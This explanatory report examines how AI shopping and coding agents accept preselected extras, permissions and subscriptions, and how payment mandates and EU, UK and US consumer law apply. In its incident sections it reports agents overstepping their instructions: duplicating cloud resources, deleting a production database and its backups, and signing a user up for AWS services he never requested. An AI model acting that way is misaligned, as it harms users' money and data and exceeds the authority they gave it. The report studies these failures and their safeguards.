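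Cuvin and colleagues also found that more capable models could be easier to manipulate. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, the failure rate rose from 38.5% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 37.6% to 71.2% but made no difference to o3's.

In one task, the agent had to choose the best air fryer, and a pop-up promoted a particular one as about to sell out. With little reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and bought a different one. With much more reasoning, it closed the pop-up but later treated the message as a possible sign of quality and bought the promoted product.

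A simpler explanation for part of the increase may be that better agents get further through their tasks. An agent that gets stuck before the checkout cannot buy an unwanted ink subscription. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks and fell for the manipulation in 38.5%, so it did neither in at least about half of its attempts. At the lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash did neither in at least 46%.

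Newer models show the opposite trend, choosing better when they reason more. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built online marketplaces in which exactly one product best met each request, then added eight ways of steering buyers towards other products. GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in 52% of attempts with little reasoning and in 90% with a lot. For GPT-5.5, the figure rose from 12% to 48%.

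Preselected extras and bundles had little effect in this test. With no steering, GPT-5.6-Sol on its low reasoning setting bought the best product every time, and adding only these defaults lowered its success rate by no more than ten percentage points. But Li and colleagues scored agents on the product they bought, so an agent that chose the right laptop and also accepted an unwanted protection plan would still have passed.

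Together with the grocery experiment, these results suggest that reasoning helps some recent models ignore options ticked in advance. Reasoning helps less reliably when the page also gives a reason to buy, such as a high rating.

### Permissions ticked in advance

Agents accept excessive permissions in much the same way. In *Visual Authority Drift*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested three models on tasks that required access to data such as photos, files or a location. Each page let the agent grant the minimum access the task needed, grant broader access, or refuse. A page might preselect access to a whole photo library when the agent needed only one picture.

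When the page preselected the broader option, Qwen2.5-VL-32B granted the right level of access in 38% of attempts, Qwen3.5-9B in 12% and GPT6-Luna in 46%. On a neutral page, the two Qwen models did so in 82% and 72%, respectively.

When the preselected option was also highlighted, the figure fell to 26% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 40% for GPT6-Luna, and stayed at 12% for Qwen3.5-9B. The agents still completed 98% to 100% of their tasks, so a user who checks only whether the job is done would find nothing wrong. If the permission stays in force, it adds to the standing permissions the user may have forgotten.

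Preselecting the minimum permissions can protect the user but make some agents less useful. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's rates of correct permissions and task completion to 100%. It also raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's rate of correct permissions to 96%, but that model completed only 64% of its tasks, down from 96% on a neutral page.

### Warnings and second checks

The simplest defence is to warn the agent. Cuvin and colleagues added descriptions of manipulative designs to their agents' instructions, which reduced the failure rate by 12% on average. When a separate model inspected each page and pointed out suspicious elements, the rate fell by 28.6%. Both methods worked best against visible pressure, such as countdown timers and popularity claims, and helped less with designs that take several steps to undo.

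Wang and colleagues told agents to grant only the minimum permissions. When the broader option was preselected, the instruction raised the share of correct choices from 38% to 74% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but only from 12% to 20% for Qwen3.5-9B.

They had much more success with a method that hides the page design from a second check:

1. The agent lists the available options as plain text and proposes one.
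2. A separate run of the same model reads the user's request, the list and the proposal, but does not see the page.
3. If the two disagree, both reconsider.
4. If they still disagree, the agent follows the checker.

This produced the right permission in 96% to 100% of attempts when the broader option was both preselected and highlighted, and the agents still completed 98% to 100% of their tasks.

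For the couple's purchase, the checker would receive the request to buy a printer and get it working, along with a list containing the printer and an $8 monthly ink subscription. It could not see that the shop had ticked the subscription, so it would have to judge whether the request called for one. However, Wang and colleagues tested permissions rather than purchases. The method also depends on the agent listing every option correctly, because the checker never receives an extra that the agent overlooks on the page.

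A poorly designed check can make results worse. One alternative checker inferred a fixed rule from the user's instruction and blocked anything that broke it. On neutral pages, this cut Qwen3.5-9B's correct permissions from 72% to 38%.

Li and colleagues had agents determine what the user wanted before browsing, then check the decision before buying. On a set of shopping tasks, this raised GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of buying the best product from 12% to 67%. Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4% with the same procedure, so the model has to be capable enough to carry it out.

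### When a person watches

In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, 80% of supervisors avoided harmful defaults, compared with 33% of people working alone. But the groups were small, and these percentages probably represent 8 people out of 10 and 4 out of 12.

The choice of agent also mattered. When Tang and colleagues first tested six agents without supervision, the four that ran on Browser Use (with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) all left the harmful default in place, while OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent stopped to ask the user. Participants then supervised Operator, so the 80% reflects Operator's questions as well as the participants' answers.

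Some supervisors ended the task at the first surprise, which is safe but leaves the user without what they wanted. Supervision also did not always help. On a site that made optional registration look compulsory, 40% of people working alone avoided creating an account, compared with 25% of supervisors. The groups were too small to show that supervision made things worse. An unnecessary account still gives the user one more thing to keep track of.

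The supervisors also had trouble following the agent's decisions. Thirteen said they had to guess why it had done something, and one assumed it had picked the cheapest product. Participants were happy to delegate form-filling and searching, but wanted to make decisions about money themselves.

A request for confirmation is useful only if somebody considers it. In the test by Guo and colleagues, OpenAI's agent often paused to ask permission and received an automated yes. It avoided preselected options only 24% of the time. The study in which participants supervised Operator used a different version of OpenAI's agent and different websites, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable. But the automated replies resemble those of a user who approves everything out of habit, which the participants supervising Operator did not do.

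### From one checkout to a year of purchases

The number of unwanted commitments a household would acquire depends on these acceptance rates and on how often its agent encounters a preselected subscription. How often that happens varies by shop and with whether the law bans pre-ticked boxes. Tests make the problem look more common than it is because researchers put a manipulative design in every task. The UK government's shopping study found that many defaults on real sites are harmless.

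Suppose the couple's agent makes 100 purchases a year and finds an unwanted subscription preselected in four of them. At the average rate for the five agents on live websites, it would accept three. If the couple shopped for themselves, they would accept 2.2 at the rate for people. If they cancel a quarter of their subscriptions each year, they would eventually hold 12 with the agent and about 9 without it. If only one purchase in 100 came with such a subscription, the totals would be 3 and 2.2. An agent that shops more often than the couple did would accumulate more subscriptions than they would, even if it resisted ticked boxes as well as they do.

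It is also sometimes unclear whether an agent made a mistake. Most of the test instructions did not mention extras, so researchers had to decide what the user would have wanted. One sample task from Guo and colleagues asks for a pizza and ends "Keep all the other options as default." An agent that left a paid extra in that order arguably followed its instructions. Other tests use extras that are easier to judge. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), for example, describes a shop that adds an unrequested donation to the cart.

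Applying any of these rates to a new model is also risky, because results differed greatly between models in the same experiment. The tests on live websites and those by Cuvin and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, which their makers have since replaced. Halimeh and colleagues used newer models, but warn that companies may update a model without changing its name.

The most important gap is that each shopping test ends after one order and the next starts with no history. An agent therefore never has to notice that the user already has cloud storage, or that a subscription it accepted in March has gone unused since April. The tests can detect an unwanted extra in a single order, but not drift or duplicates across several purchases.

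Companies have begun to offer agents that keep working for the same person. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) describes several, including Meta's Muse, which pursues continuing goals and asks before buying, and Cue, whose agents would have their own email, phone and wallet. The closest test is *OptionWorld* (2026), in which a model acts as a long-term assistant and receives new information each day. Its instructions are to ask before making commitments that are irreversible or depend on the user's preferences. This kind of simulation can test an assistant's day-to-day judgement but can't measure what real households end up paying for.

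No published study appears to have tracked the commitments an agent made for a single user over several months. The companies that run these agents presumably have many of the records such a study would need, including what the agent signed up for, what the user later cancelled and what nobody used.

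## Products and services that agents pick on their own

An agent often has to make choices that no seller has made in advance. If the couple with the printer ask their agent to back up their scans, the agent picks the company, the plan and the amount of storage.

The agent can go wrong in three ways. It may make a poor pick, such as a plan that costs more than an equally good one. It may pick a good plan that duplicates storage already included in the couple's phone contract. Or it may do something the couple didn't request, such as signing them up for a photo editor. Researchers have measured poor picks in controlled experiments, but the evidence for duplicates and unrequested actions comes mostly from individual incidents.

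### A mock marketplace

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated online shop called ACES and had agents buy everyday products such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. In each of eight categories, the agent saw a single page of eight Amazon products in two rows of four. The researchers told the agent that the shopper had no particular requirements and that it should use its own judgement about what would suit a typical person.

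Product choices varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent choosing at random would have bought it 12.5% of the time. In some categories, the agents bought only a few of the products. For example, they never bought the Amazon Basics or Arrow staplers.

To find out what influenced these choices, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added three labels at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a warning that few items remained. They then fitted a model in which each product j has a score U_j, made up of contributions from all these features and from the product itself. The probability that the agent chooses product j is

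P(j) = exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)).

All three AI models favoured products with lower prices, higher ratings, more reviews and the "Overall Pick" label, and avoided sponsored products. A product's position on the page also mattered. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, making the agent about 3.4 times (exp(1.224)) as likely to choose it there as the same product directly below.

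The table applies the published estimates to eight identical products. Without any position effect, every figure would be 12.5%.

| Position on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
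| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

Telling the agents to ignore a product's position made no significant difference. Strong position effects also remained when the agents received a plain list of products instead of a web page.

An arbitrary pick may still be a good one, since several of the eight products might suit the shopper equally well. Allouah and colleagues therefore ran separate tests in which one product was clearly best. When the products differed only in that one was rated 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29%. When one product was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical ones, the older GPT-4o failed to pick it about a quarter of the time. Missing a 1% discount on a $50 purchase costs the shopper 50 cents, and the agents made far fewer of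 these mistakes when the discount was 10%.

The newest models in the study also made almost no mistakes when the shopper specified a budget, colour or brand. Users can therefore avoid much of the arbitrariness by stating what they want, but they often delegate a purchase because they don't want to think about these details.

### Small differences that decide most purchases

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, compared agents with people more directly. Their software, ABxLab, alters web pages before an agent reads them. Each agent started with two product pages open and had to put one of the products in the basket. The researchers used 50 pairs of similar products, with ratings at most 10 points apart on a 100-point scale and prices at most 50% apart.

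In some trials, one product had an extra sentence under its title, such as a claim that it was a best seller or an expert's top pick. Cherep and colleagues tested ten of these nudges on 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. They also had 30 people make 50 choices each between the same products.

The order of the products changed the probability that people would choose one by 4 percentage points. A higher rating changed it by 5 points, a lower price by 9.4 and a nudge by 9.9. The agents responded more strongly to all four, often three to ten times as much, and the largest effects exceeded 90 points.

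Suppose two storage plans are equally attractive apart from their ratings. If the higher rating has an effect of 5 percentage points, 52.5% of customers choose the higher-rated plan and 47.5% choose the other. With a 90-point effect, the split is 95% to 5%. A company with a slightly better rating could therefore win nearly all the customers who use an agent, even if many would have preferred its competitor.

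It's harder to say how many of these choices were poor. As in the grocery experiment, the agents had no stated preferences to follow, so relying on price or ratings was reasonable. Some of the nudges contained useful information, such as an offer of a free second item. But the order in which an agent opens two pages has nothing to do with which product is better.

### Repeat purchases after a model update

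A household's agent may start choosing different products even if the household changes nothing. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's purchases in the mock marketplace shifted substantially between products. The model also switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row.

Switching to another company's model can have a similar effect. If someone's agent bought the Fitbit while running on Claude Sonnet 4 and later had to replace it while running on GPT-4.1, it would choose the same watch only about a quarter of the time, assuming it ignored the earlier purchase.

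When an agent switches brands of toilet paper, the change hardly matters, because the household uses up one pack and buys another. But a subscription continues after the agent's preferences change. Suppose the couple's agent chooses one cloud storage company when they buy a laptop in March and, after an update, a different one when they buy a phone in June. Both plans may be good value, but the couple now pay for two.

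The agent could avoid this by looking up its earlier choice and keeping it unless there is a good reason to switch. If it switches, it also has to cancel the old plan. If it never reconsidered the choice, the plan would gradually stop suiting the user as prices and needs changed.

Sellers can also change what agents prefer. Allouah and colleagues gave another AI agent sales data and had it rewrite product descriptions to attract AI buyers. A single rewrite significantly raised sales in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain in market share was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. When an agent seems to pick a product on its own, the seller may therefore have influenced the choice.

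### The tools that coding agents choose

Whenever someone asks a coding agent for a feature without naming a tool, the agent picks one. Some tools are free libraries (collections of ready-made code). Others, such as hosting and databases, can carry a monthly fee. Either kind can be hard to replace once other parts of the program depend on it.

For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent requests such as "add user authentication" in four new software projects. They used three Claude models and collected 2,430 responses, of which 2,073 had an identifiable main choice. The agent chose Stripe for 91% of payment systems and GitHub Actions for 94% of automated testing and release systems. It always chose Vercel to host JavaScript projects.

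The agent asked a question or requested permission instead of choosing in about 8% of all responses. It was most likely to do this when the right tool depended on facts it did not have, such as how many users the program would serve.

The most common choices changed between models here too. The table shows what an older and a newer model chose most often for three tasks. Caching means keeping copies of data for quick reuse.

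| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Database library for JavaScript | Prisma, 79% | Drizzle, 100% |
| Background tasks in Python | Celery, 100% | FastAPI BackgroundTasks, 44% |
| Caching in Python | Redis, 93% | Custom code, 50% |

Ong and Vikati did not test whether the chosen tools were any good. A tool might be popular because it is the best available, or only because it appeared often in the model's training data. They also used Claude Code to identify the choices in its own responses. Their company, Amplifying, sells research to software companies that want coding agents to choose their products, so it benefits if people believe these choices matter.

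Newer models may sign users up for fewer services. Amplifying's follow-up, *What Fable Actually Chooses*, repeated the same requests with two later models. Custom code made up 21.4% of Claude Fable 5's choices and 20.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5. When an agent writes a small feature itself, the user has no new account or bill, though someone has to maintain the code. In about a third of its custom builds, Fable named a product that could replace the code later.

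An agent's maker may also benefit from the agent's choices. Amplifying reports that Dots, an OpenAI agent, builds apps on OpenAI's own platform by default instead of using outside services. That may be convenient for the user, but OpenAI has an interest in the default, as does a shop that preselects its own ink subscription.

### When agents can open accounts themselves

Fable sometimes wrote its own code because it could not sign up for a service. In one project, it explained that the database service Supabase required an account and access keys that only the user could create. The need to sign up therefore kept Fable from committing the user to a new service.

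Companies are now removing that obstacle. In April 2026, Cloudflare (2026), which provides hosting and other internet services, announced that agents could open accounts with it, start paid subscriptions and register web addresses. The system works through the payments company Stripe. Users must accept Cloudflare's terms and provide a payment method, but they don't need to know which services exist, because the agent chooses from a catalogue. Stripe offers services from more than 60 providers this way.

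If the user's email address already belongs to a Cloudflare account, the agent has to ask for access to that account instead of opening another. But the agent can still start a database with one provider when the user already has a suitable one elsewhere.

By default, Stripe also limits the agent to $100 a month with each provider. An agent that used five providers could spend $500 a month without exceeding any limit. The premium limit in Australia's voluntary insurance code had the same weakness.

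### Duplicate cloud resources

Studies of new projects can't show whether agents duplicate what a user already has, because new projects contain little to duplicate. Agents do take some account of the project they are working on. In the study by Ong and Vikati, the agent chose different tools for Python and JavaScript projects, which it could tell apart by reading the files. But a project's files may not show which services its owner pays for.

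An incident from May 2026 shows how duplicates can arise. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes how someone gave an agent full access to an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and told it to scan DN42, a computer network run by hobbyists, by a deadline. The agent rented five powerful machines and other services, then ran its setup template repeatedly, creating duplicates of the whole system.

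The owner found out a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job, so the agent had chosen poorly even before it created duplicates. Spending alerts were little help because AWS billing data can be up to 24 hours late. AWS records each new machine within minutes, but customers have to set up an alert to be notified.

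In the other incident, the agent lacked a record of what already existed. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He used Terraform, a program that sets up cloud services from a written description and keeps a file listing what it has created. In February, he had Claude Code run Terraform on a new computer but forgot to copy the file. Terraform therefore treated the account as empty and began creating everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

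The clean-up did far more damage. While the agent was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev copied the old file to the new computer so that the agent could compare both sets of resources. The agent replaced the new file with the old one, then used Terraform to delete everything it listed, including his real course platform. This erased two and a half years of student work and the automatic backups. AWS recovered the data a day later.

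Fortune (2026) also traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. It had advised him to keep his new project separate from the old one, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

Both cases show that an agent can create duplicates when it, or the software it uses, doesn't keep track of what exists. No study appears to have counted the duplicate or abandoned cloud resources that agents leave behind, so it is unclear how often this happens. News reports are a poor guide because they favour large bills and lost data. A forgotten server at $8 a month is closer to the kind of commitment that accumulates silently, but it would attract no attention.

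Agents can also help find such leftovers. *AWS Bill Shock Preventer* (Jamison, 2026), published on AWS's site for startups, gives an agent instructions to search an account for idle resources and missing budget alerts, then write the commands to remove what it finds. Grigorev's experience is a good reason to check those commands against an accurate record before running them.

### The AWS sign-up nobody requested

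The clearest example of an agent signing a user up for services he had not requested is an anecdote from September 2026. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) reports that Christian Posta asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services, and he was not sure what else it had changed.

Posta is an executive at Solo.io, a software company that makes tools for supervising agents. Smith's article presents Posta's experience as one reason the company built agentdesktop, a free program that shows employers which AI tools are running on their staff's computers and lets them restrict what those tools can do. Solo.io plans a commercial product based on it. Because the company benefits from the story, independent confirmation is more important.

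Posta does not appear to have published his own account, and Solo.io's launch post, *Introducing agentdesktop*, does not mention the incident. It isn't clear which services the agent chose, what they cost or whether Posta had approved a request without reading it closely. Whether he would have had to pay for them is a separate legal question.

Smith also reports that the husband of Idit Levine, Solo.io's chief executive, asked Claude to fix a computer problem and discovered days later that it had changed other settings. This story comes from the same company, so it adds little independent support. The two anecdotes suggest that agents sometimes do more than users ask, but they can't show how often agents open unwanted accounts.

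The missing details also affect how to classify what happened to Posta. If the repair needed a cloud service, the agent was filling a gap in his instructions, though it should still have asked before opening an account. If the repair would have worked without one, the sign-up went beyond his request, even if the service was cheap and useful. A record of what the agent did and why would show which explanation is correct and which services Posta needs to cancel.

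## Payment mandates, consumer law and the question of who consented

Whether someone has to pay for what their agent bought depends partly on what they authorised, which ordinary payment records don't show. Several companies are therefore developing mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Google announced its system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and contributed it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins. The group is drawing on AP2 and a similar system from Mastercard to write common standards (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

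### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the couple ask their agent to buy a printer and stay online while it shops. Under AP2, as AP2's *Flow Examples* describes it, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the final version.
2. The agent asks the company that holds the couple's payment details, such as a digital wallet, which cards are available, and picks one.
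3. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the couple are buying and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the amount, the seller and the card, and goes to the wallet company and the payment processor.
4. A separate approval screen shows the couple both mandates. They confirm, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen signs for them.
5. The wallet company checks the payment mandate and releases a token that stands in for the card details. The shop checks the cart against the checkout mandate and takes payment.
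6. The shop and the payment processor send back signed receipts.

Both mandates include a hash, a short code computed from the shop's signed cart that changes if anyone alters the cart. If the shop added a $20 cable after the couple approved the purchase, the hash in the mandates would no longer match the cart. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, AP2's current specification, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the approval screen must run on ordinary software rather than a language model.

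These checks protect the couple from a cart that changes after they approve it, but not from one that was already wrong. If the shop preselected the $8 ink subscription and the agent left it in, the couple could easily approve it with the same fingerprint that approves the printer. AP2 leaves the contents of the cart to the shop's system, so it doesn't require a label showing which items the couple requested and which the shop added.

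### When the user is absent

The version released in April 2026 added purchases that an agent completes while the user is away. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, gives the example of buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

For this kind of purchase, the couple sign "open" mandates, which set conditions instead of approving a particular cart. The agent first has to repeat back what it thinks they want. The open mandates identify the agent, so no other agent can use them. When the agent later finds a cart that meets the conditions, it signs "closed" mandates for that cart with its own digital key. The shop and the payment companies check the closed mandates against the open ones. If the shop isn't sure what the couple want, it can require them to come back and confirm.

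AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limits that an open payment mandate can contain. The main ones are below.

| Limit | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The size of each payment | The number of payments |
| Recurrence | How often the agent may reuse the mandate, and optionally how many times | Charges the seller makes on its own |
| Budget | Total spending under one mandate | Spending under other mandates |
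| Allowed payees | Which sellers the agent may pay | Whether the user already has the product |
| Expiry | When the mandate stops working | Commitments the agent has already started |

One sample mandate lets the agent spend up to $200 at a single shop within an hour, and the agent spends $199. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, but it doesn't require mandates to expire. The documentation defines the amount range in cents, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. A company that misread an amount in cents as dollars would let an agent spend a hundred times what the user intended.

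The recurrence limit works well when the agent makes each payment itself, as with a monthly order of printer paper. But with many subscriptions, once the agent has signed up, the seller charges the card every month without the agent presenting the mandate again, so the limit doesn't obviously apply to those charges. A limit on the amount wouldn't have stopped the free trial of the scanning service either.

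### Keeping the household insured

Purchases can add up to far more than a user expected even if every payment stays within its limit. Suppose that in January the couple tell their agent to "keep the household insured". They sign a mandate that allows payments of up to $30 each, as often as needed, with no total budget or expiry date. Over the year, the agent buys five policies.

| Month | Policy | Monthly payment | Problem |
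|---|---|---|---|
| January | Home contents | $28 | None |
| March | Phone | $9 | The home policy already covers phones |
| June | Year-round travel | $16 | The couple take one trip a year |
| August | Laptop | $11 | The home policy already covers laptops |
| November | Appliances | $14 | The manufacturers' warranties still apply |

By November the couple are paying $78 a month, or $936 a year. When they signed the mandate, they were thinking of something like the home policy, which costs $336 a year. Every payment was below $30 and went towards insurance, as they had instructed, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted to spend $936 a year.

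A separate mandate for each policy wouldn't solve this. AP2 counts spending separately for each mandate, so five mandates with yearly budgets of $360 each would together allow $1,800.

A single budget of $360 for all insurance would cap the total, but it could stop the wrong payment. If the agent paid every premium itself, it would have spent $337 by the end of August, leaving $23. In September the $9 and $11 payments for the duplicate policies would still go through, but the $28 payment for the home policy would fail, and the couple could lose the only policy they needed.

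AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits, so someone could write a rule against duplicate insurance, but it is hard to find a company able to check it. Each insurer sees only the policy it sells. The wallet company may see all five payments, but it doesn't know what the policies cover. Australian pension funds faced much the same problem when each could see only its own members' accounts. The agent is in the best position to compare the policies, but it would be checking its own purchases.

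### A record without a remedy

Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives a simpler example in Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction, and the payment company can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the instruction.

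AP2 should prevent this mistake at shops that use it, because the agent would have no mandate for the purchase. Luitel objects that when something does go wrong, AP2 preserves evidence but doesn't determine who bears the loss. That question is outside the specification's scope, as are how long companies must keep the evidence and how a user can obtain it.

A mandate may make a refund harder to get. Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how shops can use AP2 within a wider shopping standard, describes the checkout mandate as proof that "protects business". In the insurance example, each insurer could produce a valid authorisation for its policy. The couple would have to argue that the agent had misunderstood a vague instruction, and the insurers had no part in that misunderstanding.

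Card networks have their own rules. Visa requires companies that let users order through agents to register with it, verify each user's instructions, enforce the limits the user set and keep records, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). A company that follows these rules will probably avoid fines from Visa, but its customers can still bring claims against it for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority they gave it.

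Users may have less success with their bank. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares an agent to someone you have lent your credit card to. If they buy the wrong thing, the bank still treats the purchase as authorised. Kiplinger reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only card provider offering protection against mistaken purchases by AI. The article suggests giving an agent a separate account with a small balance, which limits total spending more reliably than several mandates can.

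US debit card rules support the comparison with a borrowed card. If a consumer gives someone a card, payments by that person generally don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. However, these rules refer to a person, and how they apply to software isn't settled. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) notes that there is generally no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent.

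The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would address part of the problem. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records and to work under limited permission that the user can withdraw. It would also direct the government's standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user gave an agent authority. Luitel points out that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the records held by the shop and the payment company. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that the bill would make certain platforms give authorised agents access on the same terms as their users, which bears on disputes like the one between Amazon and Perplexity.

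### Whose agent is it?

In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on the same day as its research paper *Agentic AI and consumers*. Under the guidance, businesses are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

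Most of the guidance concerns agents that businesses use for tasks such as answering customers' questions or processing refunds. If a printer shop's chatbot adds an ink subscription to an order without asking, the shop is responsible. The couple's own agent is in a different position because it is supposed to act for them, and against the shop when the shop's interests conflict with theirs.

The guidance also covers the service that the agent's provider sells to the couple. The closest example it gives is a comparison service that uses an agent to find the cheapest deals. The service should tell customers how much of the market it searched and whether it has links with suppliers. A provider that hid a commission from the ink company could therefore be breaking the law. But the guidance doesn't address whether the couple have to pay for something their agent accepted.

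The research paper does consider agents that work for consumers, and law firms have drawn attention to different parts of it. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* (2026) lists manipulative design among the risks that the CMA thinks autonomy makes worse. *Custobots and consumer law* (Malloch and Rust, 2026) reports that the CMA starts from the view that consumer law applies whether a person makes a decision directly or delegates it to a bot. That view makes clear that sellers still have duties, but not how they can fulfil a duty to inform or ask the customer when only an agent visits the website.

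### Ticked boxes in EU law

Tests found that shopping agents usually leave paid extras selected. If the couple's agent leaves the ink subscription ticked at a shop in the EU, the couple have probably not agreed to pay for it. Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive requires a seller to get the consumer's express consent to any payment on top of the price of the main product. If the seller infers consent from a default option that the consumer would have had to reject to avoid the extra payment, the consumer is entitled to a refund of that payment.

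The rule depends on how the seller obtained consent, so it should not matter whether a person or an agent overlooked the box. The shop might argue that the ink subscription is a separate contract rather than an extra charge on the printer. It would then have to show that the couple had ordered the ink and acknowledged that they would have to pay, which would also be difficult with a ticked box.

The answer is less certain if the agent noticed the box and decided that the couple would want ink. The shop could then argue that it relied on a decision rather than silence. However, it would receive the same unchanged box either way, so it could not tell whether the agent had made a decision.

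The EU's highest court used similar reasoning about consent to data collection in its 2019 Planet49 judgment. Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box agreeing to tracking cookies. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent, because nobody can tell from an unchanged box whether the user agreed or never read the text beside it.

Under Planet49, if a page preselects access to a whole photo library and the agent leaves the setting alone, a company that needs the user's consent to process those photos can't rely on that default. It is less clear whether the user has consented if the agent actively switches the setting on. EU data protection law defines consent as an informed indication of the person's own wishes, and a general instruction to "get the photo book printed" may be too vague to count.

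Neither rule helps with choices the agent makes unprompted. If the agent opens a storage plan that no shop had preselected, the user has no pre-ticked box to challenge. The outcome depends on the ordinary law of representation, which Rida summarises for EU countries. A user generally has to honour a purchase only if it falls within the authority they gave the agent, or if their behaviour gave the seller good reason to believe the agent had authority.

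The EU is also introducing digital identity wallets that could hold proof of this authority. Rida gives the example of a certificate stating that an agent may spend up to €100 on someone's behalf. The certificate would help a seller check a single purchase but, like a payment mandate, wouldn't show what the agent had already bought elsewhere.

If an agent goes beyond clear instructions, Rida expects the user to make a claim against the company that provides it, under their contract or product liability law. Product liability is unlikely to help with unwanted subscriptions, because the EU's revised rules cover software but compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses. The couple would therefore have to rely mainly on their contract with the provider.

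### The same box in the UK

The UK kept the EU's rule on extras after Brexit. Under its Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, a customer doesn't owe an additional payment if the seller inferred consent from an unchanged default, such as a pre-ticked box. The seller must refund any such payment it has taken. The couple would probably have the same right to a refund for ink in London as in Paris.

Other parts of the regulations are harder to apply to agents. A seller must give consumers the main details and the total price directly before they order. It must also make sure they acknowledge the obligation to pay, usually through a button labelled, for example, "Buy now".

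CMS's *AI shopping agents* considers a user who asks for a blue T-shirt in size XL for between £30 and £40, from any shop, and never sees the shirt the agent picks. CMS thinks it might be acceptable for the shop to give the required information to the agent alone, but no court has tested this. CMS compares this to asking a relative to buy something online with your card, and notes that AI could make such delegation much more common.

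A UK or EU customer normally has 14 days to cancel an online purchase, but up to a year longer if the seller failed to explain this right. If explaining it to the agent counts as explaining it to the couple, the 14 days could pass before they learn that the contract exists.

CMS also warns that providers can't avoid responsibility through their terms and conditions. A clause excluding all of a provider's liability to consumers would be unfair under UK law, and so unenforceable.

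### Contracts made by software in US law

American contract law is more likely to treat the ticked box as an agreement. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law published in 1999 and adopted by every state except New York, covers purchases made by software. It allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. Its drafters reasoned that people show their intention to make contracts by programming and using the software.

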